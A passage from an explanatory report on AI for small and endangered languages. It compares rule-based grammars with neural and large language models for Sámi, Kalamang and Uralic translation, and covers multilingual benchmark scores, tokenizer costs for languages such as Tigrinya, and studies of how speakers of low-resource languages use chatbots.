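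| Training data | Sentences fully correct | Words fully correct | Part of speech correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sámi only | 12.0% | 37.6% | 59.7% |
| North Sámi and 120 template sentences | 13.0% | 42.2% | 66.4% |

The templates clearly improved the scores for very little work, but the scores are still low. The transducer gave an average of 1.8 readings per word. If the correct reading is always among them, choosing one at random would be right at least 1/1.8, or 56%, of the time. The network did worse than this because it could also produce readings that the transducer did not give. For example, it labelled *im* ("I don't") as a past-tense verb, although the word has only one possible reading. Some errors may also come from converting the labels between two systems.

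*Next to nothing*, by Antonsen and Trosterud, had described a hand-written grammar of only 115 rules for the same job in 2011. Hämäläinen and Wiechetek cite its recall as 0.98 and its precision as 0.87, meaning that the rules kept the correct reading 98% of the time and that 87% of the readings they kept were correct. The network was scored with different measures, and its test sentences came from rule-based output that people had corrected, so a direct comparison might favour the rules, but the gap is large. Hämäläinen and Wiechetek wanted a method for languages that have no linguist to write such rules, but their method needs a transducer, which usually requires a linguist too.

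The next year, *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (Hämäläinen, 2021) made a general case for combining the two methods. Hämäläinen disagreed both with researchers who saw no reason to write rules when neural networks worked for languages like Hindi and with those who thought only rules could work for endangered languages. Rules can be very accurate, and people can correct mistakes in them directly. They also document a language and let linguists test their ideas about its grammar. But no transducer will ever contain every word, and a neural network can handle words it has never seen, though it makes more mistakes.

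Hämäläinen proposed using rules to generate training examples, to remove bad examples from existing data, and to answer first when a program runs, leaving a neural network to handle only what the rules cannot cover. The South Sámi results modestly support using rules to generate examples. They more strongly support letting rules answer first, because the rules would have handled *im* before it reached the network.

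Data for endangered languages are often messy as well as scarce. Two copies of the Skolt Sámi word *kuälmadlåkka* can look identical on screen, but a computer treats them as different words if the accented letters were typed differently. Rules for cleaning text can fix this, but they don't solve the shortage of annotators. Wiechetek, Pirinen and Kappfjell (2025) had too few people to annotate South Sámi sentences, so they used a rule-based parser instead, but spelling and grammar mistakes in the texts often made it fail.

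### What language models get from a grammar book

Large language models made it simpler to combine hand-written rules with learned models, since a developer could put a grammar written for people into the prompt. An early test used Kalamang, an endangered language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia that was almost absent from training data. A model with a Kalamang grammar book in its prompt could translate to some extent, which suggested that it had learned from the book's explanations.

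In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's translated example sentences and words from its explanations. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored 100 test translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human one.

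| In the prompt | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Gemini translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book, which is more than five times as long. The explanations seemed to help when it translated into Kalamang, but most of that advantage disappeared when Aycock and colleagues made the examples clearer by adding a word-by-word analysis, with which Gemini scored 33.7. Scores also closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This probably explains why even the explanations alone were better than nothing, since they mention many Kalamang words. A small translation model trained on the examples for an hour on one processor scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini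 with the whole book.

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Hire a Linguist!*, also found that vocabulary mattered most. They gave GPT-4 dictionary entries, output from transducers and a grammar for eight languages. Its average BLEU score, another measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 0.5 to 10.5, and was already 8.2 with the dictionary but no grammar book. One of the researchers, who knew no Manchu, then translated 35 Manchu sentences with the same kind of help and scored 20.3, against 9.1 for GPT-4, so the material contained a good deal that the model failed to use.

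These models are now outdated, but newer ones still have trouble applying a grammar. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on invented languages, which could not have appeared in their training data. Accuracy dropped markedly as the grammars and sentences grew longer.

Models do better when someone else applies the grammar rules for them. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt for Xibe, spoken in China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One listed the grammar rules relevant to a sentence, and the other arranged the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of that sentence. The analysis raised the average rating of Chintang translations produced by Google's Gemma 4 31B from 43 to 65 out of 100, though another language model did the rating. But the analyses relied on grammatical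 annotation that people had already made for every test sentence. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the analyses, the models copied the format but often got the grammar wrong.

Hämäläinen had suggested using rules to produce training data, and grammar books can also supply it. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini extract rules from three grammar books and use them to write new sentences. They tried 32 versions of the method per language and compared them with training on the books' real examples alone. The artificial sentences helped in 75% of the versions for Kalamang, 59% for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect, and only 16% for Mandan, a North American language with very complex words. For Kalamang, putting sections of the book in the prompt worked better than any of the 32 versions.

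### Rule-based tools for four Uralic languages

A transducer can analyse each word for the model, so the model does not have to apply a grammar book by itself. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, November 2026) tested this on Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four languages of Russia related to Finnish. All four have transducers and dictionaries in the GiellaLT collection. The test used 68 sentences of literary prose in each language, and the transducers recognised between 91% and 98.5% of the words.

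The study covered 31 open models with between 0.6 and 27.8 billion parameters. Ten of them translated in all directions, and the other 21 only to and from Komi-Zyrian. There were seven conditions, though not every model ran them all:

- The model received only the sentence and a request to translate it.
- The prompt also gave each word's dictionary form, grammatical reading and dictionary translations, which a program had looked up beforehand with either six or thirteen tools (two conditions).
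- The model could look things up itself through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. It had six tools that each handled one word, thirteen tools, or a single tool that handled a whole sentence (three conditions).
- The model received the instructions for using tools but no tools, to show whether the longer instructions did any harm by themselves. They lowered the scores somewhat.

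An expert linguist then read 816 English translations by the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, and accepted those that conveyed the same event and participants without adding or omitting anything. The table shows how many of the 68 sentences in each language passed.

| Language | No help | Analyses in the prompt | Six tools to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komi-Zyrian | 8 | 17 | 23 |
| Moksha | 1 | 11 | 11 |
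| Erzya | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Udmurt | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Total (of 272) | 13 (4.8%) | 43 (15.8%) | 55 (20.2%) |

Without the analyses, the model often wrote a fluent sentence about something else. It translated a Komi-Zyrian sentence about a man who blacks out and falls to the floor as "The sun had set; without the city, Tatiana felt very lonely." With the analyses, its mistakes were usually smaller. For example, it translated the Erzya for "Father began to laugh" as "The aunt laughed." Completely unrelated translations fell from 54 to 24 in Erzya, with similar drops in Komi-Zyrian and Moksha.

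The Udmurt results suggest why. The Udmurt dictionary has no English side, so the prompt could include only dictionary forms and grammatical readings. In the other three languages, between 74% and 80% of the words came with an English translation. The analyses did not improve the Udmurt translations, and Chelombitko and Hämäläinen conclude that the dictionary produced the gains in the other languages. This fits the results for Kalamang, but it doesn't explain why the number of accepted Udmurt translations rose to ten when the model called the tools itself. Perhaps the extra steps gave the model more chances to revise its translations.

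Chelombitko and Hämäläinen ran no significance test on the linguist's judgements, but the totals allow a rough one. If the linguist never accepted the same sentence both with and without the analyses, then 43 sentences passed only with them and 13 only without them. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries, and any overlap would make the evidence stronger. The advantage of tools over analyses, 55 to 43, is much less certain. With no overlap, a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many sentences passed in both conditions. These estimates slightly overstate the evidence, because the sentences in the four languages are translations of the same 68 originals.

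The researchers tested the chrF++ scores for statistical significance by repeatedly drawing random samples of the sentences. Including analyses in the prompt significantly raised scores in 25 of the 30 combinations of ten models and three languages, with no significant losses. According to the study's text, all ten models improved in Komi-Zyrian, Moksha and Erzya, but its full results show small losses for the smallest model in two of these languages. In Udmurt, the typical change was slightly negative.

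Letting models call the tools was much less reliable. Fourteen of the 31 models never called them, and 11 of those could not produce a call that the software could read. About half of all calls used an unsupported language code, and thousands specified Komi-Permyak when the text was in Komi-Zyrian. Of four models that called the tools regularly, only Qwen3.8-27B translated Komi-Zyrian better with them. A developer could prevent some of these failures by setting the language code in advance. Putting the analyses in the prompt is even simpler and also works with models that cannot call tools.

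One linguist judged one model on 68 sentences per language. The study didn't test large commercial models, which may need less help. Even in the best condition, the linguist rejected four out of five translations.

### When each method is cheaper

Rules take the least work when the task is narrow and a close relative of the language already has good tools. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) says a trained developer may need as little as two weeks to build a transducer if a description of a related language exists. In *Reusing Grammatical Resources for New Languages* (2010), Antonsen, Trosterud and Wiechetek argued that their North Sámi grammars saved considerable work on Lule and South Sámi, and even on the unrelated Faroese and Greenlandic. Rules also make sense where errors do the most harm, as in a spelling checker or a program that teaches word forms.

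Translated sentences are cheaper to produce than a grammar when fluent speakers are easier to find than linguists. In the Kalamang experiment, adding 400 translated sentences to a prompt that already contained the grammar book's examples and a word list raised the score for translation into English by about 12 points. If a speaker needs three minutes per sentence, that is 20 hours of work. Writing a 500-page grammar takes far longer, and the book's explanations did not measurably improve translation. A community that wants translation software and has money for only one should pay for translated sentences. A grammar may still be worth writing for other reasons.

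Combining hand-written rules with a learned model takes the least work when the rules already exist, because most of what remains is programming. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) describes such a combination for Bashkir, which has well over a million speakers in Russia. Adding a hand-checkable grammar program to a language model raised translation quality from 16.14 to 25.71 BLEU without retraining the translator. For Udmurt, the best next step is probably to add English translations to the dictionary. Writing a transducer from scratch just to help a language model translate would be hard to justify on present evidence, since most of the benefit seems to come from the dictionary.

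These experiments all involve labelling or translating sentences that somebody else wrote. A chatbot also has to decide what to say, keep track of earlier messages and write in the language itself. In the Uralic study, the outputs for the four languages were often in the wrong language. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception to the average results. With tools, it roughly doubled its chrF++ scores for translation into Komi-Zyrian and Erzya and also improved in Moksha, but it got worse in Udmurt. Nobody judged these translations by hand, so we don't know whether a speaker would find them usable.

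Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to conversation, in which GPT-4 had to pick the right reply from four options. Giving it dictionary and grammar material raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points in Manchu and Arapaho and by 6 in Gitksan. But picking a reply is much easier than writing one, and a model can find the right reply by looking for words that also appear in the message.

Translation scores could also make a chatbot look worse than it would be in use. At the best condition's 34% success rate, it would understand three Komi-Zyrian messages in a row only about 4% of the time. The real figure could be higher because people usually send a chatbot simpler sentences than those in a novel. They can also rephrase a question when the answer makes no sense, and a chatbot may give a useful answer even if it misses a detail that would make a linguist reject a translation.

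## How well chatbots work in small languages, and what each answer costs

On Global-MMLU, a widely used test, the best chatbots now do almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The test asks multiple-choice questions about academic subjects in 42 languages. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, its model Claude Fable 5.2 gets 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, 99.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in Chinese. Yet Yoruba, spoken mostly in Nigeria, is not on ChatGPT's list of supported languages.

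The gap was much wider in 2024. Anthropic reported a Yoruba figure of 64.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80.3% for a later model, both on an older set of translated questions. The company then changed tests, so part of the rise from 80.3% to 98.5% may come from the new questions. But the 2024 figure is probably about right, because a competitor's results were similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o answered 94.8% of a set of school science questions correctly in English and 65.8% in Yoruba, or 69% of its English score. OpenAI reported 27.3% in Yoruba for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardly better than guessing among four options.

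### Four languages since 2024

Yoruba has little text online, but it is not a small language. For smaller ones, the most detailed recent results come from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test they built at RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services company. They had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small language models compared each result with the original and rated how much of the meaning was left, from 1 to 5. The final score is

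(average rating − 1) / 4,

so a score of 1 means that no meaning was lost, and 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4, for "mostly preserved". Three professional linguists rated 300 of the results as a check, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the models' averages.

The table shows scores on the 50 hardest sentences. "Reasoning" is text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

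| Language | Speakers (millions) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.5 without reasoning (2026) | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cusco Quechua | under 1 | – | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The sentences are translated from English, so English can't be in the table and German serves as the standard. Basque was 0.29 behind German in 2024 and is now 0.16 behind, so the gap has shrunk by nearly half. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may be even smaller.

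Finnish has far more text online than Basque, yet it scores hardly better. Grammar may be part of the reason. Both languages use a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and many of the hardest sentences depend on which of two people did something. Indonesian, which also has only one such pronoun, scores just 0.77 with about 200 million speakers, while Icelandic, which has separate ones, scores 0.92 with 370,000. Burkert and his co-authors did not test this explanation, but they warn that a low score reflects both a model's weakness and the difficulty of carrying English meaning into a particular language. If grammar does matter, some of Basque's remaining gap would exist even if the model's Basque were perfect.

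The improvement is larger in the ten languages with the least support in the sample, which include Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Maltese. GPT-4o averaged about 0.38 in these languages, as worked out from its overall score and its scores in the other languages, while GPT-5.5 averages 0.74. In the nine languages with the most support, not counting English, the average rose only from 0.83 to 0.89, so about two thirds of the gap between the two groups has closed in two years.

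On the scale that Burkert and colleagues use, none of the 29 languages is endangered. The closest evidence for an endangered language comes from the Uralic experiment described earlier, in which a linguist accepted none of the 68 Erzya sentences that Qwen3.8-27B translated without help. That experiment used a much smaller model and a different test, so its result can't be added to the table, but it suggests that performance drops steeply somewhere below Quechua.

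### How the tests are made

The cheapest way to test a model in 40 languages is to translate an English test. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual tests made up of 242 datasets. It counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of these were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself and the rest were partly adapted.

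Translating an exam makes scores comparable across languages, but the questions are still ones an English-speaking examiner chose. A Yoruba version of an American exam doesn't test whether a chatbot can explain how to register land in Ibadan. Translated questions also tend to follow English word order and phrasing, which may make them easier for a model trained mostly on English. And if a model was trained on the English questions and answers, it may recognise them in translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that the usual checks for leaked questions miss this because they look for matching words.

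Multiple-choice tests also inflate low scores, because a model that knows no Yoruba will get about a quarter of the answers right if there are four options. If it scores 90% in English, guessing alone would give it a Yoruba score equal to 25/90, or 28%, of its English score. This matters little for a relative score of 98.5% but a lot for the 46.1% that Anthropic reported for its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. High scores can mislead in a different way, because a model may pick the right answer without being able to write a Yoruba sentence.

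*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing a model's answers when the same content and question appear in English and in another language. It then subtracts the loss that already occurs in Portuguese, a language with plenty of text. The average remaining loss across 16 other languages was larger than chance could explain. This method measures understanding better than an exam does, since answering requires no knowledge beyond the text provided.

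Most languages have no tests. The 51 test collections cover 219 languages, about 3% of those in the world. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 with the fewest resources usually have tests for one to three, most often translation or sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Hardly any tests check whether a chatbot follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests in these 160 languages.

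The small languages that get tested are likely to score better than small languages in general would. Burkert's team needed sentences that educated speakers would agree were right or wrong, so they chose only languages with a settled spelling and an accepted authority on grammar. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts, and Romansh and Skolt Sámi would probably have failed the same conditions. Languages that meet these conditions tend to have a state, an academy and schoolbooks, which also provide good text for models to learn from.

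### Understanding, writing and speaking

Translating into Basque and back requires a model to write Basque as well as read it, but the judges and the linguists saw only the original English sentence and the one translated back. A model could fill its Basque with Spanish words and still turn it back into good English, without lowering its score. The test would also have missed the Vallader chatbot's borrowing from other Romansh varieties. A high score shows that the meaning was preserved, which is enough for someone asking about a bus timetable but not for a school that wants to use the text as an example for children to learn from.

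Burkert's team also tested grammar directly. Linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half of them with a mistake, and each model had to classify the sentences as correct or incorrect. One Fijian sentence used *kana*, "to eat", where the grammar requires *kania*, "to eat something", and three of five models marked it correct. On a scale from −1 to 1, where guessing scores 0, the best models reached only 0.36. Most did no better than guessing and tended to accept incorrect sentences.

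These results understate how well the models do, because the linguists were paid only for sentences that at least two of five models misjudged. On ordinary mistakes, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. A chatbot can therefore catch many of a learner's mistakes but may miss subtle ones, including those that native speakers often make and that are common in its training text.

Different models lead in different skills. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 did best at translation, while Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best at writing in the hardest languages. The paper also found that a company's claim to support "100+ languages" was least informative about the languages for which users most needed information.

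None of these scores measures speech. A talking chatbot has to recognise spoken words and pronounce its answers, and both depend on recordings, which many languages with some text lack. GPT-4o handles text and sound in a single network, so some of what it learns from text might carry over to speech. But even the strongest text models may not produce speech. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as that model's input and only text as its output, so a developer would have to add a voice from elsewhere, as Bendel's students did for Vallader and Basque.

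### Why some languages need more tokens

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its list of tokens from a large sample of text. The most common method starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often and joins them into a new token. It then repeats the search, counting the new token as a unit, until the list reaches a set length, such as 200,000 tokens.

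If most of the sample is English, the tokenizer joins "t" and "h" early, and "th" and "e" soon after. Before long, every common English word has its own token. Letter pairs from a language that is rare in the sample occur so seldom that the tokenizer joins few of them, so its words stay split into several tokens.

The script also makes a large difference. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in the Ge'ez script, used for Tigrinya in Ethiopia and Eritrea, takes three. The Tigrinya greeting ሰላም has three letters and nine bytes. A tokenizer with no vocabulary for Tigrinya would need nine tokens for it, one per byte, while "Hello" usually takes one token.

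In 2023, researchers described this as a hidden tax on languages, and Burkert's team measured it again for the models of 2026. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-5 fits 4.8 characters of English into a token but only about 0.57 characters of Tigrinya, so Tigrinya needs 8.4 times as many tokens per character. Khmer needs 3.0 times as many as English, and German 1.1 times. Languages in the Latin alphabet avoid the largest increases, which helps to explain why the Nigerian company in an earlier example would pay only about a third more in Hausa.

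### One answer in English and Tigrinya

The ratio per character exaggerates the difference for a whole answer. A Tigrinya letter stands for both a consonant and a vowel, so the same content takes fewer letters than in English. The table assumes an answer of 1,200 characters in English would take 750 in Tigrinya. It also assumes a price of $10 per million tokens and a speed of 100 tokens per second. The figures for characters per token come from measurements by Burkert and colleagues.

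| | English, OpenAI tokenizer | Tigrinya, OpenAI tokenizer | Tigrinya, Google tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the answer | 1,200 | 750 | 750 |
| Characters per token | 4.8 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Tokens | 250 | 1,310 | 580 |
| Cost | 0.25 cents | 1.31 cents | 0.58 cents |
| Time to write | 2.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Answers that fit into 1 million tokens | 4,000 | 760 | 1,700 |

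With OpenAI's tokenizer, the Tigrinya answer costs about five times as much as the English one and takes five times as long to appear. Google's tokenizer would need less than half as many tokens as OpenAI's for the Tigrinya answer. This comparison doesn't depend on my assumption about length, because both tokenizers split the same text. The choice of provider matters even more for Khmer, where Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers need nearly six times as many tokens as Google's.

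The last row concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's holds a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. That is plenty for a conversation in any language. The window in early versions of ChatGPT held about 4,000 tokens, enough for 16 such answers in English but only three in Tigrinya, even with today's tokenizer. This problem has almost disappeared for ordinary users, but it still affects developers who want to put a grammar book or a collection of leaflets into the prompt.

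Companies sometimes replace their tokenizers, but the new ones don't always help small languages. Alibaba's newer Qwen models need about 45% fewer tokens for Thai than its older one did, but about 14% more for Tigrinya. Comparing a language's token count with that of English can also mislead. Between Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and 4.7, the ratio of Tigrinya to English tokens fell from 6.2 to 4.5 because English now needs about a third more tokens, while a Tigrinya text needs almost exactly as many as before.

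### The cost of getting equally good answers

Speakers of small languages may also need a more expensive model or setting to get the same quality. In German, GPT-5.5 does equally well with and without reasoning, so a German user can choose the cheaper setting. In Quechua, reasoning raises the score from 0.38 to 0.64. Companies charge for the tokens a model uses to reason, and on the grammar test GPT-5.5 produced 84 times as many tokens with high reasoning as without. That figure is extreme because the answer itself was a single word, but even a far smaller increase could add more to a Quechua speaker's costs than the tokenizer does.

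Choosing a smaller model has a similar effect. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's comparison, keeps 98.1% of its English score in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. If a company gives its free users a small model to save money, Yoruba speakers will notice the lower quality much more than Spanish speakers will.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also do worse in small languages than commercial models such as those behind the big chatbots. *HealMed* (2026) found that commercial models correctly answered 79% to 84% of medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialised medical model got more than 60%. *DeepSEA* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash's mathematics score dropped only from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in low-resource Southeast Asian languages, while open models' scores dropped much more. A community that wants to be independent of OpenAI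 or Google, as the Swiss developers of IdiomVoice do, therefore has to accept weaker answers for now or train an open model further itself.

### What falling prices change

If the price per token fell by 90%, the English answer in the table would cost 0.025 cents and the Tigrinya one 0.13 cents. Tigrinya would still cost about five times as much, but the difference would shrink from about one cent to a tenth of a cent per answer, and that difference affects a company's bills more directly than the ratio does.

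The price per answer can determine whether a service for users with little money is viable. Someone who asks three questions a day receives about 1,100 answers a year, which cost $14 in Tigrinya at the original price and $1.40 at the lower one. If advertisers pay $2 a year to reach that person, the company loses money at the original price and makes money at the lower one. An English speaker who brought in the same $2 would have become profitable much earlier as prices fell, because a year of English answers cost only $2.75 at the original price.

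When prices keep falling, a token penalty works like a delay. If prices halved every year, an answer in Tigrinya would fall to any given cost a little over two years after the same answer in English. If prices fell tenfold every year, the delay would be less than nine months.

Prices are already low for simple tasks. Burkert's team paid about 23 cents, at July 2026 prices, to have Gemini 3.5 Flash judge 3,000 sentences in 30 languages with minimal reasoning, or less than a hundredth of a cent per sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning cost about $240 for the same job and did slightly worse. For translation, however, the more expensive models were usually better, so the savings are smallest on the task where small languages need the most help.

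### Small languages as a by-product

Many of these improvements had no obvious commercial reason. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has about 170,000 speakers and makes up roughly 0.0001% of Common Crawl, yet GPT-5.5 scores 0.78 in it, more than in Basque. Subscriptions from Bhutan could not plausibly pay for much work on Dzongkha, so the language probably benefited from work OpenAI did for other purposes, as Romansh did when GPT-4 appeared. On this view, when companies make their models better at reasoning and at large languages, the models also get better at small ones.

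Not every strong new model is reasonably good at small languages. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, scores 0.84 in German but only 0.05 in Basque and 0.02 in Khmer. GPT-4o mini, a small model released two years earlier, scores 0.54 in Basque. Burkert and his co-authors note that some developers exclude a language's data entirely, while others deliberately invest in it. A model can improve in a small language with little extra effort only if its developers left some of that language in the training data.

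Maltese has very little text on the web but scores 0.88, close to German. Burkert's team attribute its good results partly to translated texts and long-term public support, which Maltese has as an official language of the European Union. OpenAI's good results in Maltese may therefore be a by-product of translations that European institutions regularly pay for.

The published scores are also a biased test of the by-product explanation. A company that reports its Yoruba results has a reason to improve them, so a high score could reflect deliberate work on the language. Languages that no company reports on and no well-known test includes would provide better evidence, especially endangered ones without a state. Until someone collects that evidence, the explanation is well supported for small languages with official status and some text, but little more than a guess for most others.

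## What speakers report, and whether exclusion harms their languages

People whose language a chatbot handles badly can switch to another language, put up with the mistakes or stop using it. Test scores don't show which they choose. In Undark's *When AI Doesn't Understand You*, Angelo Valerio Toma describes typing a Wolof proverb into a chatbot and getting an answer in broken French. The chatbot answered a greeting in Hausa only with an apology for not understanding. Toma doesn't name the chatbot, and two prompts are too few to judge it by, but there are now records of what thousands of people did.

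### Switching to English

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. The users came from 227 countries and territories, and each had at least five conversations. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who chatted mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, while in Asia, Oceania and Africa it was larger. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

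Daepp and Slaughter compared this with how 15 language models scored on a multilingual exam. The models averaged 64.6% in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages. Most languages with scores below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that point, use rose with the score.

People may well have switched because the models were bad at their languages, but Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and there are other possible reasons. Regular chatbot users in 2024 probably knew more English than their neighbours, especially in poor countries. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and its share was highest in poor ones. Many African schools teach in English, so a pupil pasting in a homework question would have used English even if the model had been good at Yoruba.

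The sample also makes it hard to compare languages. It had at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken in only one country could not reach even half a percent of all users, while Spanish speakers could come from about twenty countries. This limit can't fully explain why some languages were rare, because Arabic is also spoken in many countries and was still rare.

*Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a smaller study, found the same preference for English among students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life. The researchers expected the students to switch languages often when talking to a chatbot, but the students mostly used English. This may be because the chatbot opened in English and people tend to adapt to the language of whoever they are talking to, although the researchers had told the students they could answer in another language. The students may instead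 have expected English to work best, since 90.5% of them already used AI regularly. The researchers suggest varying the opening language in future studies, which would help separate these two explanations.

Daepp and Slaughter propose testing on a larger scale by watching what happens when a company releases a model that is much better in some language. If people in a country where that language is spoken soon used less English while their schools and jobs stayed the same, earlier models' weakness in it would be the most likely reason they had switched to English.

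### Staying away

Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) argues that some people will give up on chatbots. Someone who asks for an email in Tamil and gets a muddled draft in English may decide that the tool is not worth the trouble. The article includes no survey of such people, but adoption figures are consistent with the idea.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI. It sorts 147 countries and economies by how much web text exists in their dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource-language countries also tend to be poorer, with less electricity and internet access and a different age structure. When the researchers gave more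 weight to comparison countries that resembled them in these respects, the gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to about 2.1. Differences in wealth, infrastructure and age were therefore associated with more than four fifths of the gap.

Misra and colleagues estimate that 12.1% would use AI if the dominant language had more resources, compared with the 10% who use it now. They call the remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points a shortfall of about 20%, which is relative to current use. Relative to the estimated 12.1%, the shortfall is 17%.

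They also estimated the gap in three other ways.

| Method | Gap in 2025 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted model (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting only | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with regression | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

All four estimates are similar, but two of the intervals just include zero. The intervals are wide because few countries with well-resourced languages resemble the low-resource group. After weighting, the comparison group provided only as much information as about 21 countries would. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between 2024 and 2025.

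They did not adjust for schooling or literacy, so differences in education may explain part of the language gap. Their country labels are also rough. They label the Democratic Republic of the Congo high-resource, presumably because of French, but label Côte d'Ivoire low-resource even though French is its official language too. Many Congolese speak languages that chatbots handle badly, so including them in the comparison group probably makes the effect of language look smaller than it is.

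The figure provides very little information about minority languages. Misra and colleagues give Inuktitut as an example of a low-resource language, but Canada, where most of its speakers live, counts as high-resource because of English. National averages also hide Vallader speakers in Switzerland and Welsh speakers in Britain.

It is harder to find out how many people stay and put up with the mistakes. A conversation in bad Hausa looks the same in the records whether the user noticed the errors, ignored them or believed them.

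### Alexa in Galicia and the Basque Country

Echo speakers in Spain used to play an advertisement between songs that invited people to ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, how to say "I love you" in Italian. AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT-like models boom, but small languages remain in shadows*, apparently from 2023, reports what happened with two of Spain's own languages. Anyone who asked for "good morning" in Galician got the reply that Alexa did not speak it yet. A request in Basque for the time sometimes led to an answer that Alexa had possibly not understood, followed by an offer to teach the user how to wish someone a good day in French. (Alexa's languages may have changed since.)

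About one person in five in Spain has Basque, Galician or Catalan as a mother tongue. If a voice assistant doesn't understand them, most can switch to Spanish. AlgorithmWatch writes that some people in Basque fishing towns such as Bermeo and Lekeitio speak no Spanish and may live with relatives who own an Amazon Echo. These people can't switch, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many there are and quotes none of them.

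Amazon had little to gain from solving the problem, because a bilingual family that talks to the speaker in Spanish is already a customer. Adding Basque would bring in only a small extra margin, d in the profit formula.

Carlos Rodríguez, who worked on Catalan at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, told AlgorithmWatch that his group had asked Google, Meta and Amazon several times to collaborate, but that they did not seem interested. The researchers also had much less text to train models on, with about 1.7 billion words of Catalan compared with up to 135 billion for Spanish. Researchers in Galicia got half their training data by adapting text from Portuguese, which is closely related to Galician. This method is not available for Basque, which has no close relative.

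### Fewer occasions to use a language

A language loses an everyday use when its speakers switch to another language for something they used to do in it. When a Basque teenager asks a chatbot a question in Spanish, Basque loses a use if the teenager would otherwise have asked a grandmother in Basque, but not if the alternative was a web search in Spanish. Usage records don't show which of these happened, because they begin when the person opens the chatbot.

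Young people in Wales use less Welsh online than the software allows. They can type it on any social network, but the BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media* reports that in a survey of about 1,600 young people, a large majority of children communicated mainly in English there, even with other Welsh speakers. The sample affects this result. According to the Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people*, over a third had been taught mainly in English and spoke very little Welsh. Welsh was much more common among those who had learnt it at home or at a Welsh-medium school.

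Better software alone is therefore unlikely to bring a language back into teenagers' chats if they habitually use English with each other. It could still help those who want to use Welsh but find the tools inconvenient.

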